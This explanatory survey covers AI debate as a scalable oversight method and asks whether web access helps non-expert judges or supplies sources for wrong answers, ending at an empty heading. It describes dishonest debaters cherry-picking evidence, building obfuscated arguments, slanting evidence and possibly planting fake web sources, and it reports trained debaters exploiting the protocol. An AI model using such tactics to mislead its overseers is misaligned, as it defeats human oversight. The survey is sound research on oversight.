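# AI debate with web access: does it help non-expert judges or supply sources for wrong answers?

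## How AI debate works and what web access changes

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less knowledgeable judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train models on questions that people cannot answer themselves. The best-known positive results since then come from debates over a single short text. Far fewer experiments have used the open web, where a judge might find facts that settle the question, but a debater might also find pages that support a wrong answer.

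### The oversight problem

Developers train language models partly on human judgments. People rate a model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more common. This depends on raters being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of research at OpenAI in 2019, gives the example of a physicist who is paid according to how good the answers look to a layperson, and so has an incentive to give lazy and incorrect answers. Training would put the same pressure on a model that was better at physics than its raters.

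Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems when people cannot reliably judge their answers. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much a person can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and can recognise success in others without being able to perform them, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot. In a third group, the answers have flaws too subtle for the person to notice, so developers learn little from that person's ratings. Debate adds a second model with an incentive to find the flaws and explain them.

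In the original debate game, two agents see a question, each gives an answer, and they take turns making short statements. The judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards agents for winning. After training, developers can use the model's opening answer without running the debate.

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali seems better because it is warmer, until the agent for Alaska objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The agent for Bali replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that decides the choice, not a full list of each place's merits.

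AI debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds as an empirical question for each setting. Their formal results assume optimal play, so they cannot show whether it holds for real judges. Their one experiment used pictures of handwritten digits instead of language. Two programs saw a picture, and one argued for the right digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier that acted as judge. Neither could lie about a pixel, but the dishonest program could choose misleading ones. Given six random pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Given six pixels chosen by the two programs, it sided with the honest program 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the dishonest program did not have to name its false digit in advance.

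The dishonest program cherry-picked, showing real evidence that favoured its side and leaving out evidence that would have changed the verdict. It mostly lost, but its opponent could see all the evidence and so always knew what it had omitted.

### Debate, consultancy and direct answering

In the original proposal, the agents choose their own answers and may agree. Most later experiments assign the correct answer to one model, the honest debater, and a wrong answer to the other, the dishonest debater. These labels describe the assigned roles, regardless of what either model "believes". In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), a debate runs for three rounds. In each round, both debaters write up to 150 words at the same time and see each other's text only when the round is over. The judge then reads the transcript and picks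 an answer. Judge accuracy is the share of questions the judge answers correctly.

In an invented example, a story ends with a pilot, Tessa, selling her ship. The judge must decide whether she sells it to pay her brother's debts, which is the correct answer, or because she no longer trusts her engineer. Both debaters quote real lines from the story. The honest debater quotes one in which Tessa adds up what her brother owes, and the dishonest debater quotes one in which she swears never to fly with the engineer again. In the next round, the honest debater replies that Tessa swore this in a quarrel, and quotes a later scene in which the two make up. The judge, who has not read the story, now has a reason to discount the oath.

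*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual baseline, consultancy. A single model, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer while the judge asks it questions. The consultant is assigned the correct answer half the time, so a judge who believed every consultant would score 50%. A consultant with the wrong answer about Tessa would quote the oath and leave out the reconciliation, which the judge would learn about only by asking the right question. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes consultancy as the stand-in for ordinary training on human feedback. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that an everyday user deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge of a consultancy.

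To interpret a judge's accuracy, experimenters also need to know how the judge would have done with no help. One way to measure this is direct answering, in which the judge sees only the question and the candidate answers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, instead asked each judge for an answer before the debate and again afterwards. Their questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Among model judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. A judge that already gets 85% right is hardly a non-expert, so these two results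 are weak evidence about the judges that debate is supposed to help.

### A hidden story in place of expertise

In 2018 researchers could not test debate on the case that mattered, in which the debaters know more than human experts, because no language model did. As a substitute, Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters a source that the judge cannot see, so that their advantage is extra knowledge rather than better thinking. This set-up is called information asymmetry.

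Michael, Mahdi and colleagues built their debate task from QuALITY, a set of comprehension questions about lengthy short stories. The debaters read the story, and the judge sees only the excerpts they quote. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes a program that checks these excerpts. The debater marks each quotation, and the program labels it verified if the same words appear in the story and unverified if they don't. Even an innocent copying error makes a quotation unverified. The judge is told to trust only verified quotations. Khan and colleagues gave their debaters a similar tool, and human judges scored 60% unaided and 88% with debate.

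Debate has done less well when no text is hidden from the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate, consultancy and direct answering, with weaker models as judges. In a review of the field, Carro and colleagues cite it for the finding that debate does not consistently beat direct answering when the judge has access to the same information as the debaters. Some of the gain in the story experiments may therefore come from showing the judge parts of a document they lacked. This matters for web access because a judge with a browser can open the same pages as the debaters.

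### The question that the story experiments left open

Khan and colleagues say their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without a quote tool, a dishonest debater could make up a rival version of the story, and the judge would have no way to find out. They expect useful debates to rest on evidence such as quotations from trusted sources. They leave open whether the approach carries over to questions that need much more evidence than one story of about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), such as a science question on which the debaters quote published literature.

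Someone has to decide which papers deserve trust, and a non-expert judge is badly placed to do so. This problem doesn't arise when the questions are about a story, because nobody has to vet the story before using it to answer them.

Irving and colleagues considered questions too large to show to a person, including questions about the whole internet. They proposed that agents reveal small parts, such as a piece of a webpage, but added a condition: "Debate only works if this revealed context cannot be a lie". This is easy to ensure for their example, finding the best article about cats, because the question is about the pages themselves and a faithful copy is enough. If the question is whether a drug is safe, a page only shows what someone has claimed, which may be false even if the copy is faithful.

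In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a workshop talk on the debate research at New York University and Anthropic, Bowman (2023) described what the eventual system should look like. Debaters would back every factual claim with evidence the judge can check, such as links to scientific papers or code the judge can run. The judge could stay at 50-50 if neither side made a complete case. The story experiments fell short of this. The stories are available online, so the researchers had to block the judges' internet access, which Bowman called "not the setting we ultimately want to be in".

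When an audience member asked what would happen if both debaters were confidently wrong, Bowman said the method relies on the judge to check everything, including whether the evidence comes from where the debaters claim. He said this makes reliable debates very expensive. His two kinds of evidence also differ, because running code can test a claim directly, while opening a link to a paper only confirms that somebody published it.

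### Four checks on a citation

A citation in a debate can fail in four places:

1. **Existence.** The page is real and the judge can open it.
2. **Wording.** The page contains the quoted words.
3. **Support.** The words, read in context, back the debater's claim.
4. **Truth.** The claim is correct.

A quote tool can establish whether a passage exists and is quoted accurately, but deciding whether it supports a claim takes judgment. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu et al., 2023), raters could mark a cited page as inaccessible, as giving full, partial or no support, or as both supporting and refuting the statement. They judged whether the statement was true according to the citation, so their ratings did not measure whether it was actually true.

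A quotation can be accurate without fully supporting the claim attached to it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 models answer 222 clinical questions from four medical guidelines and attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied verbatim quotes for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1%. GPT-5.4 supplied them for 98.3%, with full support for 75.6%. Most of the claims that fell short had partial support. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, full support for Claude Opus 5's claims rose to 85.1%, so the model had mostly quoted too little rather than made things up. These models had no reason to mislead anyone, unlike a dishonest debater.

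A quotation can also support a false answer. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, trained a model called GopherCite to answer questions with a quotation from a web search. They tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit false answers. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported by the quotation, but only 22.4% were truthful. Asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, the model answered that they burn them, and quoted a page about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues note that if no page denies that the drink makes wings grow, a model has no quotation to support the truthful answer.

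When a debate is about a story, confirming that a quote exists and is worded correctly is most of the checking needed. The story is the only authority on what happens in it, so a line that supports a claim in context normally makes the claim true, though characters occasionally lie. A quote can still mislead when taken out of context, but the honest debater has read the same few thousand words and can quote whatever the dishonest debater left out.

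An exact quotation from the web can come from a page that is wrong, and the honest debater may never find the page that refutes it. Menick and colleagues considered approving a list of good sites but rejected the idea because even Wikipedia contains errors and no list would cover every claim of interest.

They suggested debate as part of the answer. A single study can look convincing to a reader who does not know that several others failed to replicate it, and an opponent could quote those failures. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues had made a similar suggestion in *WebGPT* (2021), after training a model to browse the web and cite what it found. The training gave the model an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters would find convincing, so they proposed that models look for evidence on both sides. Neither team tested the idea. It also depends on the opponent finding the missing evidence,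 and the debater who wants to keep that evidence from the judge can use the same search engine.

### How the web can enter a debate

The most controlled arrangement is a frozen source pool, in which researchers collect web pages before the debate and give them to the debaters, who cannot search further. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, gave debaters reference sources to cite by web address. Their prompt told each debater to prioritise sources with strong evidence for its own stance, which is close to an instruction to cherry-pick. Like the story, a pool that both debaters can read lets the honest debater learn everything the opponent might cite. But whoever assembles the pool decides how much support the wrong answer has.

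With live search, debaters look for web pages during the debate. *InspireDebate* (2025) describes a system that does this to improve debating skill, but doesn't test whether a non-expert judge finds the truth. The model picks keywords from the topic and, where it can, from the opponent's arguments, searches the web for them, and uses the results in its next argument. An honest debater could use live search to look up a suspicious citation, but a dishonest one could use it to find a reply to any objection.

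Live web access may let a model create its own evidence. Nakano and colleagues warned that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reference that looks reliable. They thought the risk from WebGPT was very low because it could only send search queries and follow existing links. A page faked this way would pass the checks that a source exists and contains the quoted words.

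The judge can search the web instead, while the debaters rely on what they know or on a fixed pool of sources. The judge can then check a source's reputation and find pages that neither side mentioned. But searching also narrows the gap between what the debaters and the judge know, and some judges will find the answer without a debate. Partly for this reason, Bowman's group wrote a harder set of questions, GPQA, in biology, physics and chemistry. Most scientists from other fields get these questions wrong even after half an hour or more with Google.

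Letting both the debaters and the judge search the web comes closest to the set-up Bowman wanted, but it makes the results harder to interpret. Accuracy could rise because of the arguments, the pages the debaters found, or the judge's own reading. A comparison with a judge who answers alone and has no browser would not separate these causes. The fairer comparison is with a judge who has the same search engine and the same amount of time but no debaters.

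## When theory says more evidence should help the judge

Web access should help the judge if lying is harder than refuting a lie, because each extra page adds another fact that a false answer has to fit. Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need, to argue that lying is harder. Their argument rests on several premises, and the open web casts the most doubt on the premise about where a debate ends.

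### How debaters corner a lie

Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are 25. The judge has no time to count them but can test whether a single number is prime. Alice has to say how many of her 26 lie in each half of the range. The true counts are 15 and 10, so at least one of her figures is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. After about seven rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests it.

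Irving and colleagues prove that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick computations can settle any problem in the class PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems with a reasonable amount of memory, though it may need an astronomical amount of time. Without an opponent, a judge who checks one model's answer can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. NP is thought to be a much smaller class than PSPACE.

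For this to work, Bob has to be able to find the false half. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may tell lies that he cannot refute, so Irving and colleagues suggest using the same model for both. With web access, this doesn't guarantee equal evidence, because two copies of a model can run different searches.

Bob also needs to refute only one of Alice's points, however many she makes. This rule keeps debates short, but people may not judge that way. If Alice makes one moving argument and one weak one, and Bob refutes the weak one, the judge may still believe the moving one. The rule also works poorly when a case combines many pieces of weak evidence, as cases built from web pages often do. For these cases, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated their confidence in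 it.

The original rules also required judges to vote against any debater caught in a lie. If lies are easier to refute than truths, the best strategy under this rule is never to lie. The experiments in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* instead let judges weigh a lie as they saw fit.

The judge also has to recognise a refutation. People tend to judge arguments by what they already believe, and Bob's reply may rest on premises that both agents accept but the judge does not.

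The debate also has to end on something that cannot be a lie. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if the coin is never shown. A primality test meets this condition, but a web page often doesn't.

Some debates that start with web pages can still end with a fact the judge can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate about a large code change. A reviewing model objects that one function returns the wrong value, and the model that wrote the code defends it by citing a library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version of the library. The judge can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the code. A debate about whether a drug is safe may have nothing comparable to look up, and each side can keep answering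 the other's web pages with more of its own.

### A small model of sources

A small model with invented numbers shows how extra evidence could make the judge less accurate. The honest debater has probability *h* of finding a source that the judge considers credible, and the dishonest debater has probability *d*. If only one debater finds such a source, the judge sides with that debater. Otherwise, the judge guesses.

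The judge is therefore right whenever only the honest debater has a source, and half the time when the two sides are level. If the two searches succeed independently, judge accuracy is

h(1 − d) + ½[hd + (1 − h)(1 − d)] = ½(1 + h − d).

In a closed text, the honest debater can nearly always find a supporting line and the dishonest debater seldom can. If their chances of finding one are h = 0.9 and d = 0.2, the judge's accuracy is 0.85. If web access raises those chances to h = 0.98 and d = 0.7, accuracy falls to 0.64, because the judge has to guess when both debaters have a source, and that now happens in 69% of debates instead of 18%.

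More evidence helps in this model only if it raises *h* by more than it raises *d*. When the honest debater already succeeds nine times in ten, *h* can rise by 0.1 at most, so raising *d* by more than 0.1 lowers the judge's accuracy. This result assumes that the alternative to the web is a document known to contain the answer, which many real questions lack. If the debaters would otherwise have no sources, the same web access would raise accuracy from 0.5 to 0.64.

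Consultancy gives the same figure. Suppose the judge accepts the consultant's answer if it comes with a credible source and rejects it otherwise. Half the time, the consultant has the correct answer, and the judge accepts it with probability *h*. The other half, the consultant has a wrong answer, and the judge rejects it with probability 1 − *d*. The judge's average accuracy is again ½(1 + *h* − *d*). A second debater who only adds a source doesn't improve this judge's accuracy, so any gain from debate must come from rebuttal.

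Debate accuracy rises if each debater can attack the other's source. If the honest debater discredits 60% of bad sources, the dishonest debater still has a credible one 28% of the time (0.7 × 0.4). If the dishonest debater discredits 10% of good sources, the honest debater still has a credible one 88% of the time (0.98 × 0.9). Accuracy is then about 0.80, while consultancy stays at 0.64 because no opponent challenges the consultant's source.

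| Setting | Honest debater has a credible source | Dishonest debater has a credible source | Judge accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Closed text | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Web, no rebuttal | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Web, with rebuttal | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.80 |

Rebuttal can also do harm. If each debater discredits 30% of the other's sources, accuracy drops to about 0.60, because the honest debater had more good sources to lose. With these web figures, the honest debater's attacks must succeed at least 1.4 times as often as the dishonest debater's for rebuttal to help. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes the same trade-off for a person reviewing one model's answer. Adding checks makes a false claim less likely to pass, but a true one more likely to be rejected. Under the paper's guarantees, a check counts as evidence only if there is a known limit on how often false claims pass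 it. In the web example, 70% of wrong answers pass a check for whether they have a credible source.

The model pessimistically assumes that the judge never compares two sources or uses any background knowledge. A judge who could tell a clinical guideline from a supplement seller's blog would do better than guessing. Researchers would have to measure how large *d* is online, and it probably varies a great deal between subjects.

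### What opposed interests can bring out

Economists studied a similar problem decades before AI debate. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition between interested parties reveals all the relevant information. They assumed the information is verifiable, so a party can withhold a fact but cannot fake one. Competition is not generally enough when the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed, but if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, it can reduce or even eliminate the decision-maker's need for prior knowledge and strategic skill.

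This is close to the argument for debate with a non-expert judge. Any fact that bears on the verdict helps one side, and that side has a reason to reveal it even if the judge doesn't suspect that anything is missing. In the story about Tessa the pilot, the dishonest debater quotes her angry oath, and the honest debater has good reason to quote the reconciliation.

Debaters in a zero-sum debate with web access still have opposed interests, but the judge can verify only the wording of a page, not whether its claims are true. The honest debater also can't disclose a fact that no search has turned up.

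Web search also lets a debater keep trying. If one search has a 20% chance of turning up a credible page for a wrong answer, five independent searches have a 67% chance, and the judge sees only the success. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) analyse a sender who runs one experiment in public and can then run more in private, reporting only the favourable results. The sender does worse than one who could commit to a single public experiment if the receiver is unsure enough about how many extra experiments the sender can run and the sender would gain from picking among the results. Likewise, if nobody discloses the search history, a wary judge might discount every citation, including the honest debater's.

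Debaters may help even a judge who can search the web. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who hears two opposing parties with one who investigates alone. It finds that hearing both sides is strictly better, even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, because the arbitrator can decide who bears the burden of proof and so learn from an inconclusive contest. For example, if a debater claims that a regulator recalled a drug but can't produce the public notice that should exist, that failure counts against the claim. The working-paper version (Shin, 1996) attributes the advantage to increasing returns. Each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last, which isn't true for an arbitrator who investigates alone.

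Deciding which side has the burden of proof is harder when both sides cite sources. The judge also has to know which records should exist, which a non-expert may not know.

*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) is less favourable to debate. In its model, an adversarial court compares the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, while an idealised neutral investigator takes the average of a sample. Neither method is always better, but the adversarial one can mislead when the best exhibits are unrepresentative. Suppose nine of ten equally good studies of a treatment find a benefit of 5 points and one finds a harm of 10. A judge shown the best exhibit from each side sees +5 against −10 and may conclude that the treatment is harmful, although the average is a benefit of 3.5. The honest debater can correct this by describing the whole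 set of studies, provided the judge can tell that the description is fair.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In all of these models, a debater who knows that an answer is wrong can show why. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this often fails. They ran debates between people, mostly about physics, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

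Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge because it is hard to factor. The honest debater can run a quick test showing that the number is not prime. The dishonest debater says it has no factors below some number X and none above X. One of these statements must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor. The honest debater can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test works.

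Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate, because a judge might see that checking the proof is much easier than finding factors. The physics arguments worry them more. In these, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would support the wrong answer and has about an even chance of being true even if that answer is wrong. The debater then defends that subclaim with another chosen the same way, and so on. Eventually, either the debater is defending something true, or the argument has accumulated enough false assumptions to make the wrong answer easy to defend. At the early branches, neither debater can tell which side contains the error.

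Honest arguments can look much like dishonest ones. The honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped had around 30 steps, with less than half the argument written out, and an error in any one of many steps could undo the conclusion. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater on a single step, a requirement Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. Letting the debaters quote Wikipedia didn't remove the difficulty. One honest argument about icebergs would probably have lost on one of its steps because its author hadn't thought enough about which quotations would be available.

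The web could shorten some of these arguments, since a debater who can cite a physics textbook may not need 30 steps if the judge trusts the textbook. But citations can also make an obfuscated argument longer. Suppose a conclusion depends on 30 cited claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being correct. The chance that all of them are correct is about 55%, yet a judge who checks a few will probably find nothing wrong. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only for arguments small enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws.

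### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that the honest side can win without finding the flaw. One debater, the prover, argues for an answer, and the other, the estimator, estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for the answer.
2. The prover breaks the question into subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for them.
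3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover breaks that subclaim into smaller ones, and the process repeats until a human judges the final claim.

The prover earns a reward for spotting an error in the estimator's probabilities and is penalized by the same measure if the error is in the other direction. In the middle rounds, the size of the error comes from comparing the estimator's earlier probability for a claim with the one its new probabilities imply. The last round uses human judgment.

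Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true while still saying that the whole argument fails. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover uses the same tactic in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point, so the prover gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw from everyone.

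The method gives up some true arguments in exchange. It requires *stability*, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims must not add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of whether most of the scientific literature supports a drug. If two-thirds of the studies do, critics would have to overturn a quarter of the supporting ones to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. For an argument that needs all 30 of its subclaims, ρ is 30.

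An honest prover with a stable argument of depth *k* earns an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(k+1), whatever the estimator does. If the prover is dishonest, an estimator with comparable computing power can limit the prover's average reward to 1/ρ^(k+1) times its share of correct answers, plus a small error. Developers need on the order of ρ^k debates to get a useful training signal. For three levels, that is 64 debates when ρ is 4 and 27,000 when ρ is 30.

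The way the 2025 preprint defined stability caused an error in its main theorem. Three of its authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version has the corrected proof. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so the judge can still get individual ones wrong. It also covers only arguments whose subclaims the prover can answer. If every available argument is unstable, the protocol rejects a true answer along with the false ones.

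Stability suits questions on which the web holds many separate studies, but it is less useful when pages repeat the same source. If a hundred articles repeat one report that has a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority also has a 10% chance of being wrong. The theorem also treats the human's final judgment as the truth. If a convincing but false page misleads the human, prover-estimator debate will reward the debaters for agreeing with that page. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic errors in human judgment among the problems that future protocols should address.

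Models may not learn to play this way. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on QuALITY, the story questions used in earlier debate experiments, with larger models as the final judge. The training failed to produce truthful reasoning, and the models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed little. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, and say that scale alone does not explain it. Both debaters started from a model with only one billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about much larger ones.

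### A correct verdict from slanted evidence

Even if the honest debater wins, the judge may also learn other things from the debate that the debater chose for its own purposes. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is while picking evidence that hints at neglected maintenance as the cause, so the judge reaches the correct verdict but nobody has examined the hint.

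Holland and colleagues study a protocol in which one debater reports a series of probabilities and the other can challenge any report. The first debater shifts each report slightly up or down according to a hidden fact unrelated to the verdict. They prove that if the shifts are small enough, the debater's chance of winning hardly changes. But the information the judge could extract about the hidden fact still grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds and the square of the shift, until little is left to reveal.

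A partial remedy is to let the opponent challenge the average error over a run of recent rounds, which exposes consistent bias even when each report looks acceptable. If the bias shifts reports by more than a certain amount, the biased debater has at most a 1 in 150 chance of winning, while an honest debater still has at least a 3 in 5 chance. Longer runs catch smaller shifts but make more work for the judge.

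The theorem is about what the debate reveals about the hidden fact, not whether a person would notice the hint or believe it. It doesn't show that honest debaters lose or that judges reach wrong verdicts. It matters for web debates because a debater with thousands of pages to choose from can support a correct answer in many ways. An experiment that records only judge accuracy would miss a slant in the debater's choice of pages.

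### Measuring the reward for honesty

Debate can encourage honesty even if debaters can find or fake support for a wrong answer, as long as they are better off supporting the right one. Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* makes a similar argument about courts. In its model, the law bases a person's fine on evidence that is easier or harder to produce depending on how that person behaved. This can deter bad conduct without the court establishing the truth, and evidence that nobody can fake is unlikely to be the best choice.

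*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes a direct measure of this incentive, the agent score difference. A model argues for the true answer in one run and the false answer in another, and the experimenter records the probability the judge assigns to the model's answer each time. The agent score difference is the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second. If the judge assigns 0.8 to the true answer in the first run and 0.6 to the false answer in the second, the difference is about 0.29. The two probabilities needn't add to 1, because they come from separate runs.

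A judge can be accurate even when the model has little incentive to tell the truth. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a judge who believes whatever a model says. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer on over 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so this judge would score very well while providing no oversight. The same thing could happen with web access. In an invented example, a model argues for the correct answer 95% of the time. Adding citations raises the judge's belief in the truthful model from 0.8 to 0.9, and in the lying model from 0.6 to 0.85. The judge's average confidence in the correct answer rises from 0.78 to 0.86. But the agent score difference, which subtracts the natural log of the second belief from that of the first, falls from 0.29 to 0.06 because the judge now believes the lying model almost as much as the truthful one.

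When two identical debaters argue for opposite answers at the same time, the judge sees the same transcript whichever debater the experimenter scores, so the measure is equivalent to scoring the judge. The measure is most useful for comparing debate with consultancy, or with a judge who works alone. In the model of sources, where the only reward is the judge's acceptance, the corresponding gap is h − d, which shrinks from 0.70 in the closed text to 0.28 on the web. Rebuttal raises it back to about 0.60.

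Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried their measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and a calculator that only some of the debaters could use. Debate gave the largest reward for honesty, and the reward grew with the debaters' persuasiveness, as Khan and colleagues had found for judge accuracy. Consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer alone, apparently because talking to the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. A calculator gives any debater the same answer to the same sum, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when each side can search for its own evidence.

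## Experiments in which both debaters quote one closed text

Results from web debates have to be compared with results from experiments on a closed text, a single fixed document that holds all the evidence for a question. The earliest of these experiments failed, and later ones suggest that judges gained more from seeing the right passages than from reading the debaters' replies to each other.

### Short debates that did not help

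In 2022, researchers at New York University began testing debate on the QuALITY questions, most of which concern science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 experienced writers to argue for a right or wrong answer in up to 500 characters, supported by one to three excerpts from the story. Writers earned a bonus each time a judge picked their answer. The 194 judges had 90 seconds to look through the story and answer each question. Depending on the round, they saw the story alone, the story with the excerpts marked, or the story with the excerpts and both arguments.

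Judges did worst with the story alone and best with the excerpts but no arguments. They benefited from having the relevant lines picked out by someone who knew the story, but not from the arguments about those lines.

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the format was at fault, because neither writer had seen the other's argument. Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments and allowed five minutes per judgment. Judges picked the right answer 74.8% of the time with the story and excerpts, 72.8% when they also had the opening arguments, and 72.2% when they had the counter-arguments too. The differences were not statistically significant, but with only 16 judges, the study could have missed a small benefit. The judges could also check the story, so they had less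 need of the arguments.

### Skilled debaters and a hidden story

The experiments in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* changed several things at once. Judges could not read the story, but they could ask questions and decide when to stop, losing a few points for each extra round. Most of the debaters belonged to the university's competitive debating team. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04).

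Judges did better in debates than in consultancies even though debates revealed less of the story, 3.5% on average against 5.8%. Debates were also shorter, at 2.7 rounds against 4.0. But in a consultancy, a consultant arguing for the wrong answer chose every quotation, and deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

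When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy, and judges scored 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were not fooled by 87% of its dishonest consultancies, so there was little left for an opponent to expose.

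### Debates between more persuasive models

Khan and colleagues had better results with models as debaters. Their stories had a median length of about 7,000 tokens. GPT-4-Turbo drafted 16 versions of each argument, and a second step selected the one most likely to persuade the judge. Each transcript had at most 900 words. Consultants could write 300 words a round, twice as many as each debater, so judges read about the same amount in debate and consultancy.

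| Experiment | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human debaters | People | 84% | 74% | Not measured |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, GPT-4 debaters | People | 78% | 80% | Not measured |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo debaters | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo debaters | Models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

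A model judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%, so debate recovered about three-fifths of the accuracy the judge lost by not seeing the story. Letting human judges question the debaters between rounds did not change the judges' accuracy.

The model judge's 54% accuracy in consultancy probably makes debate look better than it should. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) point out in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that this judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, which pulls its accuracy towards 50% whatever the evidence. The human judges' ten-point gain over consultancy is a better guide to how much debate helps.

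Khan and colleagues also tested how judge accuracy changes as debaters get better at winning. They held a tournament to rank 20 debaters, built from four models with different amounts of selection and revision. The judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, because persuasiveness helped the honest debater more than the dishonest one. In consultancy, by contrast, selecting for persuasiveness mainly improved the case for wrong answers, and accuracy fell. These results matter because debate training rewards winning. The stronger debaters also used more verified quotations and made up fewer.

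### What the quotations contributed

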